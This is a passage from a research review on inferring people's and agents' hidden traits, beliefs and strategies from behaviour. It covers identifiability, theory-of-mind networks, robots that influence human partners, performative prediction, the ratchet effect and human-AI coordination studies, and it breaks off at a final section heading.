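These methods start from a list of who is friends with whom. A model that infers both traits and ties from movement, such as one built on neural relational inference, has no such list. If Anna and Ben often visit the library on the same days, a shared taste, a friendship or a mixture of the two may fit the data equally well, and the model's choice then depends on its prior. That choice affects what the model predicts if Ben moves away, since Anna would keep visiting if she likes books but might stop if she was following him. A separate record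 of friendships would help, but by Shalizi and Thomas's argument it would not be enough.

### Hidden layers named after mental states

In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) stacked three layers of hidden variables and called them beliefs, desires and intentions. Their network predicts where simulated pedestrians are going on a campus map with 3,185 possible destinations. After a quarter of the route, its Brier score was 0.10, compared with 0.86 for ToMnet (the score is a sum of squared errors, so 0 is perfect). Removing layers made the predictions worse.

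This is not evidence that the first layer contains beliefs. The simulated pedestrians had individual preferences and took the shortest path, so there were no differences in belief for the layer to capture. The score also hardly changed between 25% and 95% of the route, which is odd for a system meant to infer intentions from movement. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the layers have no explicit grounding in real mental states.

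### Training with the true beliefs and desires

Most of the same team then tried supplying the agents' real traits during training. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians with 24 possible destinations in six categories, such as food and study. Each agent has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes are open. Every place is open, so an agent's only false beliefs are that some are closed. For each trip, the agent picks a category, then a place in it that it believes is open, and takes close to the shortest route there.

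The network receives ten of the agent's past routes, five recent ones and the first part of the current one. One component estimates the agent's preferences from the past routes. A second estimates its beliefs by comparing past with recent routes, because an agent that stops going to a favourite café may think the café has closed. Both components learn from the simulator's true values. This prevents swapped or rotated labels, since the seventh number in the belief list refers to the seventh place.

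A third component predicts the destination using only the estimated preferences, the estimated beliefs and a summary of the current route. It has no direct access to the earlier routes. This restriction, the "bottleneck", lets a researcher change one estimated belief and see how the prediction changes.

The table shows how often each system's first guess was right when it had seen half the route. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

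| System | Familiar agents | New agents | New agents with new false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past destination | 12.3% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Current route only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| Current and earlier routes | 31.5% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, trained with labels | 31.5% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| The same, with labels and bottleneck | 36.3% | 36.1% | 38.0% |
| Inverse planning | 34.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% |

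Inverse planning has the advantage of a built-in rule that agents take nearly shortest routes. When the whole route is visible, inverse planning is right 94% of the time for new agents with new false beliefs, compared with 56% for the bottleneck system.

The bottleneck's lead over the other networks is less secure than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison with five training runs per system, the labelled network scored 25.3% without a bottleneck and 19.6% with one. When the simulation contained more false beliefs, the two scored about the same. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck performs competitively and makes beliefs and desires editable.

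The system inferred desires much better than beliefs. It judged 76% of the belief entries correctly on validation data, but always answering "open" would do better, since agents believe that about 86% of places are open. On the test data, its F1 score for finding the places that agents thought were closed was 39 out of 100, compared with 24 for always answering "closed". With more false beliefs in the simulation, its F1 score rose to 52, but the score for always answering "closed" also rose to 46. The estimates contain some information about beliefs, but not much for a system trained on the true answers.

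Editing the estimates gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced an agent's estimated preferences with a preference for one other category, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When they marked the agent's actual destination as closed, its probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, an agent never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so the drop should arguably have been much larger, although the network's input also included half of a route that led there. When the researchers averaged the results for each agent, the effect was clear only for new agents.

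A stricter test made the same kind of change to the simulated agent and let it choose a destination again. The network's first guess matched the new destination in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the condition. The new destination was among the network's top five guesses in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with about 21% for five random places.

Doering and colleagues "make no claim of unsupervised identifiability". Their estimates correspond to beliefs and desires because the simulator supplied the labels, and nobody has such labels for real pedestrians.

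### When prediction is enough

A librarian planning next week's staffing needs only a forecast of visits. Swapped labels, a rotated embedding or a friendship mistaken for a shared taste won't affect that forecast as long as the residents face the same choices as before.

A new policy changes the choices people face. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model which only summarises past behaviour can still predict the policy's effect if similar policies have varied enough in the past. Denmark's very high tax on new cars had hardly varied, so Gillingham and colleagues predicted the effect of a cut by estimating drivers' preferences and simulating a market with different taxes. They found that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such estimates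 assume that people act rationally on their preferences, which past sales alone can't confirm.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show how badly a prediction can fail when conditions change. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments whose results depend partly on the patient's blood pressure. Its estimates of how well each treatment works for its current patients are exact. Two different internal models of cause and effect fit everything an observer could record. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

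| Chance of a good outcome | Internal model 1 | Internal model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A, current patients | 40% | 40% |
| Treatment B, current patients | 60% | 60% |
| Treatment A, with the second drug | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B, with the second drug | 80% | 40% |

The system would now choose treatment B under the first model and A under the second. The observer can't tell which, even though the system is competent and its past choices were perfectly predictable. But Bellot and colleagues calculate from its behaviour that the system must estimate B's advantage over A to be between −40 and +80 percentage points. In other cases the range excludes zero, so the observer can rule out a choice.

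### What narrows the possibilities

Four kinds of evidence or assumption can reduce these ambiguities:

- **Varied situations.** Moving the library downhill separates residents who dislike books from those who dislike hills. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing a fully rational agent in enough environments can reveal its reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. This fails if the agent's rationality is also unknown.
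- **Labels.** The planner can ask residents what they want and believe. Doering and colleagues also suggest indirect labels for real pedestrians. Frequent destinations could stand in for desires, and a change of route straight after a public announcement of a closure could indicate a changed belief.
- **Structural assumptions.** Examples are that people value money, or that similar people form clusters. These cost nothing to add, but the data may not reveal that one is wrong.
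- **Interventions.** Changing something deliberately breaks the link between the change and any hidden cause.

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, measured how much interventions help a world model. In ordinary recordings, agents' hidden intentions make their actions move together. If two cars always set off when the light turns green, a model may learn that one car's movement causes the other's. Ghosh and colleagues therefore made each agent act at random a fraction σ of the time and follow its usual policy otherwise. For one agent's action aᵢ, the model then calculates

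P(s′ | do(aᵢ), h) = Σ P(s′ | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, h) × P(a₋ᵢ | h)

Here do(aᵢ) means that someone sets agent i's action from outside, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, h is the history, and the sum is over all the actions the others might take. The first factor describes how the world responds to a joint action. It doesn't depend on the hidden intentions, provided that they affect the world only through the agents' actions.

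In three simulated coordination tasks, more randomness (σ) in the training recordings reduced the models' errors by a factor of up to about 100 when the agents later followed adversarial policies. Adding more recordings with the same σ helped little. Across 1,240 trained models, adding a learned causal graph made no difference when σ was held equal, except when agents saw only part of the state or the layout changed. Very high σ made the models transfer less well to altered environments.

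The method does not reveal the agents' traits. It still needs the second factor, the probability of the other agents' actions, which a trait model is meant to supply. It also needs a lot of data. Ghosh and colleagues' error bound implies that the number of recordings grows as 1/σⁿ for n agents. With σ = 0.5, this factor is 4 for two agents and 256 for eight. With σ = 0.1, it is 100 for two and 100 million for eight. Ghosh and colleagues advise against adding uniform randomness outside simulation without a separate safety system.

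A town planner can't make residents act at random but can randomise the town's own actions. To find out whether friends influence each other, the planner could give free library tickets to randomly chosen residents and track how often their friends visit the library. If friends are merely alike, as in the example above, the ticket-holders' friends will still visit with an average probability of 0.55. If that figure rises, at least some of the influence is real.

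## What happens when agents change, or react to being modelled?

A trait tracker assumes that an agent's trait stays the same and keeps producing the same behaviour. Suppose Anna turns left towards the library every morning for ten days and then starts turning right. She may have learned that the library is quieter in the evening. Her situation may have changed, because a new job starts before the library opens. Or she may be reacting to the planner, which has begun to charge a fee to residents it has identified as book lovers.

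Anna loves books as much as before in all three cases, but a tracker would probably infer that she has lost interest. The remedy depends on the cause. If Anna is learning, the tracker should give more weight to recent mornings. If her working hours have changed, the model's state should include them. If she is avoiding the fee, the model has to predict how residents respond to the planner's decisions, including those based on the model.

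### Forgetting at the right speed

In a model with fixed types, the odds that Anna is a library-goer are about 3.5 billion to 1 after ten left turns at the fork, and it would take ten right turns to bring them back to even. If the model instead includes a 1% chance each night that a resident switches type, the odds for the next morning never rise above about 88 to 1, however long Anna keeps turning left, and two right turns in a row bring them back to even. But a library-goer who never changes will still turn right on both mornings in 1% of pairs, and the odds will then fall even though the inference was correct.

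The method in *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) slowly updates one library of typical behaviours for all opponents, and quickly updates its belief about which of them the current opponent is using. Across twelve games, it had lower total regret after opponents switched strategy than the other online adaptation methods it was compared with. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still requires the opponent's strategy to stay fixed. It guarantees that its estimates approach that strategy, even if the learner keeps changing its own.

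### How LILI predicts the next strategy

Forgetting lets a model catch up with a change but not foresee it. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, tried to predict the change with a system called LILI. Two agents meet again and again. The other agent keeps to one strategy z during each interaction and may choose a new one afterwards, depending on what has just happened:

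zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(zᵢ, τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the learner's own trajectory from interaction i. The strategy z lasts longer than a passing mental state but not as long as a trait. The other agent's lasting property is f, the rule by which it changes strategy.

LILI works in four steps:

1. The learner records its states, actions and rewards during one interaction.
2. An encoder turns this record into eight numbers, which serve as a prediction of the other agent's next strategy.
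3. The learner's policy uses the eight numbers and the current state to choose actions throughout the next interaction.
4. A decoder uses the same eight numbers to predict each new state and reward in that interaction. Its errors train both the encoder and the decoder, so LILI needs no labels for strategies.

The decoder is a one-step world model, but LILI doesn't use it for imagined rollouts. The policy learns from real interactions.

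The policy maximises reward over all future interactions, so it has an incentive to influence the other agent. Xie and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to slow traffic near roadworks. If it brakes for no apparent reason, the driver behind will slow down today but overtake it tomorrow. A car that considers later interactions would first earn the driver's trust, then slow down gradually where necessary.

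### LILI's results

In one simulation, the learner chases an invisible target that moves around a circle between interactions. The target moves clockwise if the learner finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current interaction followed the target accurately. The full version learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target near the learner's starting point. It averaged a reward of −0.72, compared with −0.54 for a system that could see the target and −5.05 for SAC, a standard algorithm with no model of strategies.

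The target followed a simple rule, and LILI did worse when that rule depended on more past interactions. LILI's reward fell to −1.74 when the target reacted to the last five interactions and to −4.49 when it reacted to the last eleven, although the encoder received all of those interactions.

Xie and colleagues also built an air hockey game between two robot arms, in which the striker always aimed away from the place where the learner had last blocked. Random movement blocked 18% of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44%, while LILI blocked 91%. The learner earned a bonus for blocking shots on the left, and LILI got the striker to aim there 41% of the time. The maximum was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

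In a much smaller test with a person, one expert took 40 shots at each system, following the same kind of rule as the robot and aiming away from the last block. SAC stopped 18 shots, and the version of LILI that doesn't try to influence its opponent stopped 29. Because the expert followed a rule, the result shows that LILI can cope with human shots, but not that it can predict how people choose to adapt. Xie and colleagues found the full system too brittle for human opponents, partly because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle.

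### SILI and the value of a predictable partner

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, argue that it is often easier to stop a partner from changing than to learn how it changes. Their system, SILI, adds a stability reward to LILI:

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward − β × d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

The distance d measures how much the partner's estimated strategy has changed since the last interaction. In most of the tests, d was 1 if the strategy had changed and 0 if not. The weight β was 0.5.

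In a driving simulation, a fast car has to repeatedly pass a slow one. If the fast car moves to the left lane early enough, the slow driver keeps right the next time. Otherwise, the slow driver cuts into whichever lane the fast car last used. SILI learned to move left early. Among the systems without direct access to the slow driver's strategy, only SILI avoided all collisions.

In another task, a speaker uses signals to tell a listener where to go, but often changes what the signals mean unless the listener takes a detour to pass close by. SILI learned to take the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI discovered it after about 1,250 but soon gave it up, because the detour temporarily lowered the task reward. SILI also beat a system that could see the speaker's strategy, because that system still had to learn what every changing signal meant.

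Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some partners can't be stabilised, and that a stable strategy may be worse than a changing one. If a partner's only stable strategy earns the learner 5 points per game and a predictable cycle earns 8, a large β could make the learner settle for 5. The stability reward also ignores the partner's welfare, so a planner using it might prefer residents who never try anything new.

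### People who change how they adapt

LILI and SILI model strategies as changing according to a fixed rule. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) adds a second hidden variable, φ, for a rule that can itself change. For example, a driver may at first slow down when a car cuts in, but start speeding up to block it after this has happened several times. The strategy z describes how the driver behaves now, and φ describes how the driver will respond to the next attempt.

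The first experiment tested how long a simpler controller could keep influencing people. It treated every meeting as new and assumed that drivers would always respond in their own best interest. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator met the car 36 times. At first they often yielded, but by the end they yielded less or had found ways around it. The people in the simulator had practised beforehand until they drove well, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change.

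This controller was not LILI. Sagheb and colleagues compared their method with a LILI-type system only on simulated people, who changed their rules in ways the new method was designed to track. Their method influenced these people more often than the LILI-type system did. In a later study with 20 real drivers, their method kept its influence over 30 meetings in each of two road settings, while two controllers with static models of drivers did not. Participants found Sagheb and colleagues' method harder to predict.

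*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) studied the downside of unpredictability in a robot car. Its controller tracks a driver's strategy, which changes quickly, and their belief about whether the car will yield, which changes slowly. Thirty people each completed 20 merges with each of three versions of the car. When the car was easy to read and accommodating, people increasingly refused to let it in. An unpredictable version prevented this but lost their trust. A third version, which switched between the two styles, limited these refusals about as well as the unpredictable one.

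| Version | Median trust (out of 7) | Median comfort (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 5 | 5 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

The study gives good evidence that people adapt to a robot's habits, but weaker evidence that the controller inferred their beliefs correctly. Nobody could observe what the drivers believed, so Mun and colleagues checked the controller's estimates against values calculated with much the same assumptions.

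A robot can also influence people to learn about them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers an interaction towards moments when a person's choice reveals the most about their goal. Likewise, a planner would watch residents at the fork instead of on a straight road.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem long before robot designers did. Mi, Ming and colleagues explain in *Economic World Model* (2026) that early models of whole economies estimated how economic variables moved together. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such relations may not hold under a new policy, because people change their expectations and decisions in response. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

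Suppose the library offers free coffee on one announced day each month, and 30 extra people come that day. A model trained on these records would predict 30 extra visits a day if the coffee became permanent, or 900 in a 30-day month. But perhaps 24 of the 30 had only moved a visit from another day. With coffee every day, the same residents with the same tastes would have no reason to move their visits, so the true gain would be closer to 180.

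The critique encouraged economists to model preferences and constraints, as Gillingham and colleagues did for Danish car taxes. For the same reason, a latent trait should represent a taste for coffee rather than a habit of visiting on coffee days. SWM-AP gives the model the planner's current rules as an input, but this solves only part of the problem, because residents also act on the rules they expect next month. Those expectations may not appear in the data.

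Mi and colleagues' own model is still open to the critique. They trained a network to imitate how households in survey data spend and work. The simulated and real distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%, although changes in individuals' working hours were harder to predict. They then kept the households' decision rules fixed while fitting the rest of the economy. The simulated households can react to new circumstances, but they don't learn new rules if the government adopts an unfamiliar policy. *ADAGE* (2025) instead lets simulated agents learn new behaviour as their environment changes, which should help if real people adapt in a similar way.

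### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change behaviour even if the planner never announces a new policy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data that appear once people start using the model. A model is at a stable point, θ*, if

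θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

In words, if engineers retrain the model on the data it has helped to produce, they get the same model back.

This example uses the formulas from a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues. Half the residents live near the library and half live far away. The model predicts that each near resident will visit with probability 0.5 + θ and each far resident with probability 0.5 − θ. The planner runs more buses for residents with high forecasts, so the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. The true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ for near residents and 0.3 − 0.2θ for far ones. The first model trains on data from before the planner used any forecasts.

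| Model | θ | Forecast, near residents | True probability, near residents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Second | 0.240 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.189 |
| Third | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Stable point | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Lowest error | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

Each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point, where the forecasts are exactly right. The model with the lowest error, however, predicts 83% when the actual figure is 77%. Its error is still the lowest because it makes residents' behaviour less variable. As with SILI's stability reward, a system that minimised this error would have an incentive to make people more predictable.

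Retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose everyone avoids the library if the model predicts a crowd, and everyone comes if it doesn't. With each retraining, the model switches between predicting a full library and an empty one, and it is wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data change little enough when the model changes, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

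Even a stable model can lead to bad decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a world model can fit the data its own policy generates even when that policy is far from optimal. This can happen if no setting of the model's parameters matches the real environment.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption failed for the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study, who responded differently to the same controller after meeting it many times. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) examines a similar problem in games. A player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, but each use teaches the opponent, so the strategy's past win rate can be higher than its chance of winning the next game.

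### Why a skilled worker might hold back

People may also change their behaviour to mislead a model. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who alter details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score, without becoming any more likely to repay. Such disguise can also reduce output. Workers who expect high output to bring harder targets hold back, which is known in contract theory (the economics of incentives and agreements) as the ratchet effect. In Soviet planning, for example, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year.

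Suppose the planner hires builders for two months. Skilled builders can make ten sheds a month with effort they value at 60, or six with effort they value at 30. Unskilled builders can make only six, with effort they value at 60. The planner pays 60 for six sheds and 95 for ten. If the job lasted one month, a skilled builder would make ten sheds, gaining 35 instead of the 30 from making six.

If the work lasts two months, a builder who makes ten sheds in the first month reveals their skill. The planner can then offer that builder only 60 for ten sheds in the second month, which leaves the builder no gain. Builders who hide their skill get the original offer again.

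| Sheds in the first month | Gain in the first month | Gain in the second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Six | 30 | 35 | 65 |

A skilled builder therefore makes six sheds in the first month, like an unskilled one. Suppose a trait tracker learned from earlier one-month jobs, in which half the builders were skilled and skilled builders made ten sheds 90% of the time. After seeing six sheds, it would give this builder only a 9% chance of being skilled. When the builder made ten the next month, a tracker that allowed for change might conclude that they had learned on the job.

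Retraining on the two-month jobs would correct the forecast of first-month output but would not identify the skilled builders during that month, because the world model could predict six sheds for everyone and be right every time. A tracker that reads the whole episode, like SWM-AP's hindsight tracker, could identify the skilled builders from the second month. In a job with no known end, they might never show their skill. SWM-AP's facility task doesn't test for the ratchet effect, because its residents follow fixed rules.

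### Promises that would help

The planner could promise to make the same offer in the second month, whatever anyone produces in the first. A skilled builder would then gain 70 by making ten sheds each month, but only 65 by hiding their skill in the first month. Without the promise, the planner would have to pay at least 125 for ten sheds in the first month to make up for the builder's lower gain in the second.

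The planner could also promise to base each builder's target only on what the other builders produce. High output would then not raise a builder's own target, although the builders could still agree to hold back together. Another option is to use trait estimates only for decisions that benefit the builders who reveal their traits, such as giving skilled builders more interesting work.

The builders have to believe the promise. Once a skilled builder has made ten sheds, the planner can save 35 by breaking it. A planner that chooses the best action after every new trait estimate would do so unless a contract or law prevented it. The promise therefore has to limit the planner's policy, even when the world model predicts a short-term gain from breaking it.

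A predictable system can still be exploited. Drivers in Mun and colleagues' study pushed ahead of a car because they could rely on it to give way. A promise to keep the builders' terms fixed works because it means they gain nothing by hiding their skill.

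## What makes real people harder to model than simulated agents?

Real people are harder to model mainly because each person supplies little data and nobody can check an inferred trait against the true one. In a simulation, an engineer can generate many more episodes and look up each agent's traits. Studies with real people suggest that agents cooperate better after training with varied partners, but there is much less evidence that identifying a particular person's traits improves cooperation further.

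### Opacity, reflexivity and normativity

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three properties of social worlds. Opacity means people's beliefs and goals are hidden from the observer. Reflexivity means people respond to predictions about them, as the skilled builders did when they held back. Normativity means behaviour depends on promises, roles and rules about what people ought to do.

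Simulated agents can have these properties too, but in a form that researchers control. For example, researchers could check the types SWM-AP inferred against the true ones. They could only ask real people about their traits, and people may not know them or want to share them.

Norms are hard to model because people can break them. Suppose Ben promises to return Anna's library book on Friday. A model that assumes promises are always kept will be wrong if he forgets, but one that ignores the promise will fail to predict the consequences, such as an apology or Anna's refusal to lend him another book. Chu and colleagues suggest giving an imagined future a low score if someone in it breaks a promise without explanation, renegotiation or sanction. This still requires someone to decide what counts as a promise, and people in a real town may disagree about that.

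### Cooking with strangers

Many tests with real people use the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that a bad model of people does more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent aims for 8 points because it relies on its partner to choose well, but both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

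The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook with the imitation. Sixty people recruited online each played with either this agent or one of two agents that had trained only with AI partners. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

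This study used one network per kitchen to imitate everyone, so it did not model individual differences. The benefit was smaller with real people than with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapted to the other agents. For example, one agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move. Human adaptability can therefore hide a model's errors, which makes scores with people harder to interpret.

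Average behavior poorly predicts what someone with unusual tastes will do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wanted to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a population of AI partners added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. People also don't fit neatly into a few styles. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared people's play in one kitchen with a set of learned conventions, such as moving clockwise. Only 2,349 of 5,000 observations matched a specific convention with a probability above 50%.

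### Training with many styles

GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), explicitly represents each player's style as 16 numbers. An encoder computes them from a recorded game, and a decoder plays in that style. Drawing new numbers creates a new partner, so the cooking agent can train with a different one in every episode. The agent doesn't receive the 16 numbers, but its recurrent memory lets it adapt to what its partner has done so far.

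Eighty people played 60-second games in two kitchens, and the second kitchen allowed more strategies. FCP, CoMeDi and MEP are three ways of creating simulated partners. The table compares agents trained directly with each method's partners to agents trained with GAMMA's variations on those partners.

| Source of training partners | First kitchen, direct | First kitchen, GAMMA | Second kitchen, direct | Second kitchen, GAMMA |
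|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recorded human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

GAMMA scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, although one of those gains, from 76 to 81, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). A version that combined simulated partners with human games did best, scoring 91 and 93. But in the second kitchen it was not significantly better than the agent trained with a single imitation of all the recorded players, which scored 85 (p = 0.43). Training with one pooled model of real people was therefore competitive with training with a varied population of mostly simulated partners.

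Liang and colleagues also tried giving the agent its partner's style as an input. The agent learned faster in preliminary tests, but its performance later declined, apparently because its policy relied too heavily on the encoder's exact output. They left this version out of the main experiment.

### Identifying a partner during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, which does infer a partner's type during the game. It learns styles much as GAMMA does, but sorts them into clusters and trains the agent to respond to each cluster. During a game, every cluster predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS then updates each cluster's weight w:

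w ← w × exp(−η × loss)

The loss is high if the cluster gave the true action a low probability, and η controls how fast the weights change. TALENTS rescales the weights to add up to 1, then takes a small share of each and divides the total equally among all the clusters. This keeps every weight above zero, so TALENTS can quickly shift weight to a different cluster if the partner changes style. The 1% chance of switching type did the same for the model of Anna at the fork.

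In a study with 119 people, each participant played for four minutes with each of three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with an agent trained directly with simulated partners. This is the best evidence from these studies that inferring a person's type helps, but TALENTS also trains differently from GAMMA, so the inference may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers tested one part of the inference separately, using simulated partners that switched style halfway through a game. Without the redistribution of weight, TALENTS kept its old estimate and scored lower in the second half.

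TALENTS learned its clusters entirely from simulated agents, and acknowledges that it can only generalise to people who behave somewhat like those agents. It also had to slow the agents down, because the game allows ten actions a second and people manage three or four.

An agent can also learn from previous games with the same person. *CooT* (2025) tested such an agent with 36 people, and half chose it as their favourite partner.

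CECP, the system whose memory reflects a partner's skill, also predicted people's movements better than chance. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, which suggests that less skilled players, who most need a helpful partner, are harder to predict.

### Rules learned from human play

A planner may not need to identify individuals if it knows how people typically respond to rules. Koster and colleagues tested this idea in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using a game about public funds. Suppose four players can put coins into a fund, which grows by 60% and is then split equally among them. A player who contributes one coin gets only 0.4 coins back from it, so keeping the coin pays better, even though everyone would gain if everyone contributed. Under this equal split, real players' contributions fell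 over the game's ten rounds.

The researchers also tested a rule that rewarded players for how much they contributed and another that rewarded them for the share of their starting wealth they contributed. They trained networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the votes of these simulated players. The resulting rule reduced differences in starting wealth and penalised players who contributed little. When new groups of people tried it, a majority preferred it to each of the three standard rules.

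In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues applied the approach to a shared resource, which a planner allocates to players who decide how much to give back. The learned planner temporarily gave less to players who kept too much for themselves. With real people, it produced a larger and more equal surplus than the baseline rules. The researchers then designed a simpler rule that worked similarly, and players liked it better.

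These two studies are the closest human counterparts to SWM-AP's experiments. Their planners responded to what players had and contributed, without inferring lasting traits, and still succeeded. An imitation of typical behaviour can therefore be good enough to choose a rule for new people. Neither study shows whether adding traits would have improved the rule.

### Leaving home in a wildfire

Some decisions, such as whether to evacuate from a wildfire, are too dangerous to stage in an experiment. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) instead used surveys of people affected by two American wildfires, the Kincade fire of 2019 and the Marshall fire of 2021. Residents reported which warnings they received, how they reacted and whether they evacuated. They also rated six beliefs, such as "My home would be damaged or destroyed by fire" and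 "I might die," on a scale from 1 to 5.

The model treats each of the six beliefs as either true or false, which gives 64 combinations. At each step, it calculates the probability of every combination from the latest warning and the previous beliefs, using a language model to interpret the text. Beliefs can strengthen or weaken one another, and together they determine the predicted action. Training maximises an ELBO on the recorded actions, and the residents' ratings are used only to test the result.

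Using a small language model, the system correctly predicted residents' immediate reactions, from four options, 84% of the time and their final decisions 92% of the time. When asked directly, the same language model was right 28% and 69% of the time. Despite the 69% accuracy, its F1 scores for the two possible decisions averaged 0.41, which is what a forecaster would get by predicting the same decision for everyone.

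The inferred beliefs matched residents' own ratings much less well. The rank correlations ranged from 0.18, for the belief that they might die, to 0.41, for damage to the neighbourhood. Judging from the reported p-values, each correlation was based on about 190 ratings. Most residents rated their own risk of injury or death as low, which left little variation for the model to explain.

The study also contains a clear example of weak identifiability. Chen and colleagues use the language model to fix which direction of each hidden variable means "true". When they removed this anchor, all six correlations became negative, so the model's estimate of a belief tended to be high when the resident's was low. Its accuracy on immediate reactions still rose from 84% to 87%, so accurate predictions of actions did not reveal that the estimated beliefs were reversed.

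Residents in the model can hold different beliefs and change them during a fire, but the model has no variable for a lasting trait such as caution. It may therefore fail to distinguish a cautious resident from one who has just had an alarming phone call. Chen and colleagues did not test whether adding such a variable would help.

The ratings may also be biased because residents gave them after the fire, when they already knew whether they had left and whether their home had survived. Someone who fled may remember being more afraid than they were, which would make beliefs look like better predictors of actions than they are.

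### Few observations and few experiments

Most people rarely or never face a wildfire evacuation, and one decision can't show whether a person is cautious or merely received a frightening warning. Even everyday behaviour can require a lot of data when the types behave similarly. At the fork in the planner's town, the two types turned left with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so two mornings are enough, on average, to favour the right type by more than 19 to 1. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, it would take about 147 mornings, and the resident might change jobs in that time.

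Researchers compensate in simulation by generating huge amounts of data, but they can rarely afford to do this with people. CECP trained for three billion steps, which would take a person about 83,000 hours at ten steps a second. At the $19.46 an hour that Zhang, Liang and colleagues paid their participants, this would cost about $1.6 million. Researchers might find that money for one game, but no ethics board would approve lighting fires or evicting families to see how people respond.

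The people in the data may also differ from the people a system will work with. Liang and colleagues recruited online, and 83% of their participants were under 38. About half said they were new to Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games, so a style inferred in the first game could be out of date by the last. Carroll and colleagues removed games in which two people together scored less than one could have alone. That is reasonable for cleaning a small dataset, but a real assistant would have to work with those people too.

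Finally, there is no agreed list of the traits that matter in real people. The simulated agents in SWM-AP had hidden traits chosen by design, so it was known what a good tracker should find. For people, GAMMA uses 16 unnamed numbers, TALENTS uses however many clusters a statistical criterion selects, and Chen and colleagues use six beliefs from a theory of how people respond to danger. Prediction accuracy doesn't settle which traits to include, since reducing the six beliefs to four lowered accuracy on immediate reactions by only about one percentage point, although two beliefs were clearly too few.

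### The Fragile Families Challenge

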